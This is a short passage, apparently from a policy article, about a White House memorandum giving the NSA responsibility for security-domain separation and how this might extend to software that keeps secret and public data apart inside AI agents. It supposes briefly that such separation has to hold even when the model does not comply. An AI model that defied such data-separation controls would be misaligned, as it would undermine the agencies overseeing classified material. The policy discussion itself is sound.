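The White House's June memorandum makes the NSA responsible for guards and for "alternative technical solutions for the separation of security domains". It also covers separation between classification levels on a single system. These passages do not mention AI agents, but their wording is broad enough that the NSA could set requirements for software that keeps labelled data apart inside an agent. An agency that wanted to let an agent read both secret reports and public websites would need such software, and would have to show the NSA's testers that the separation holds even when the model does not comply with it.
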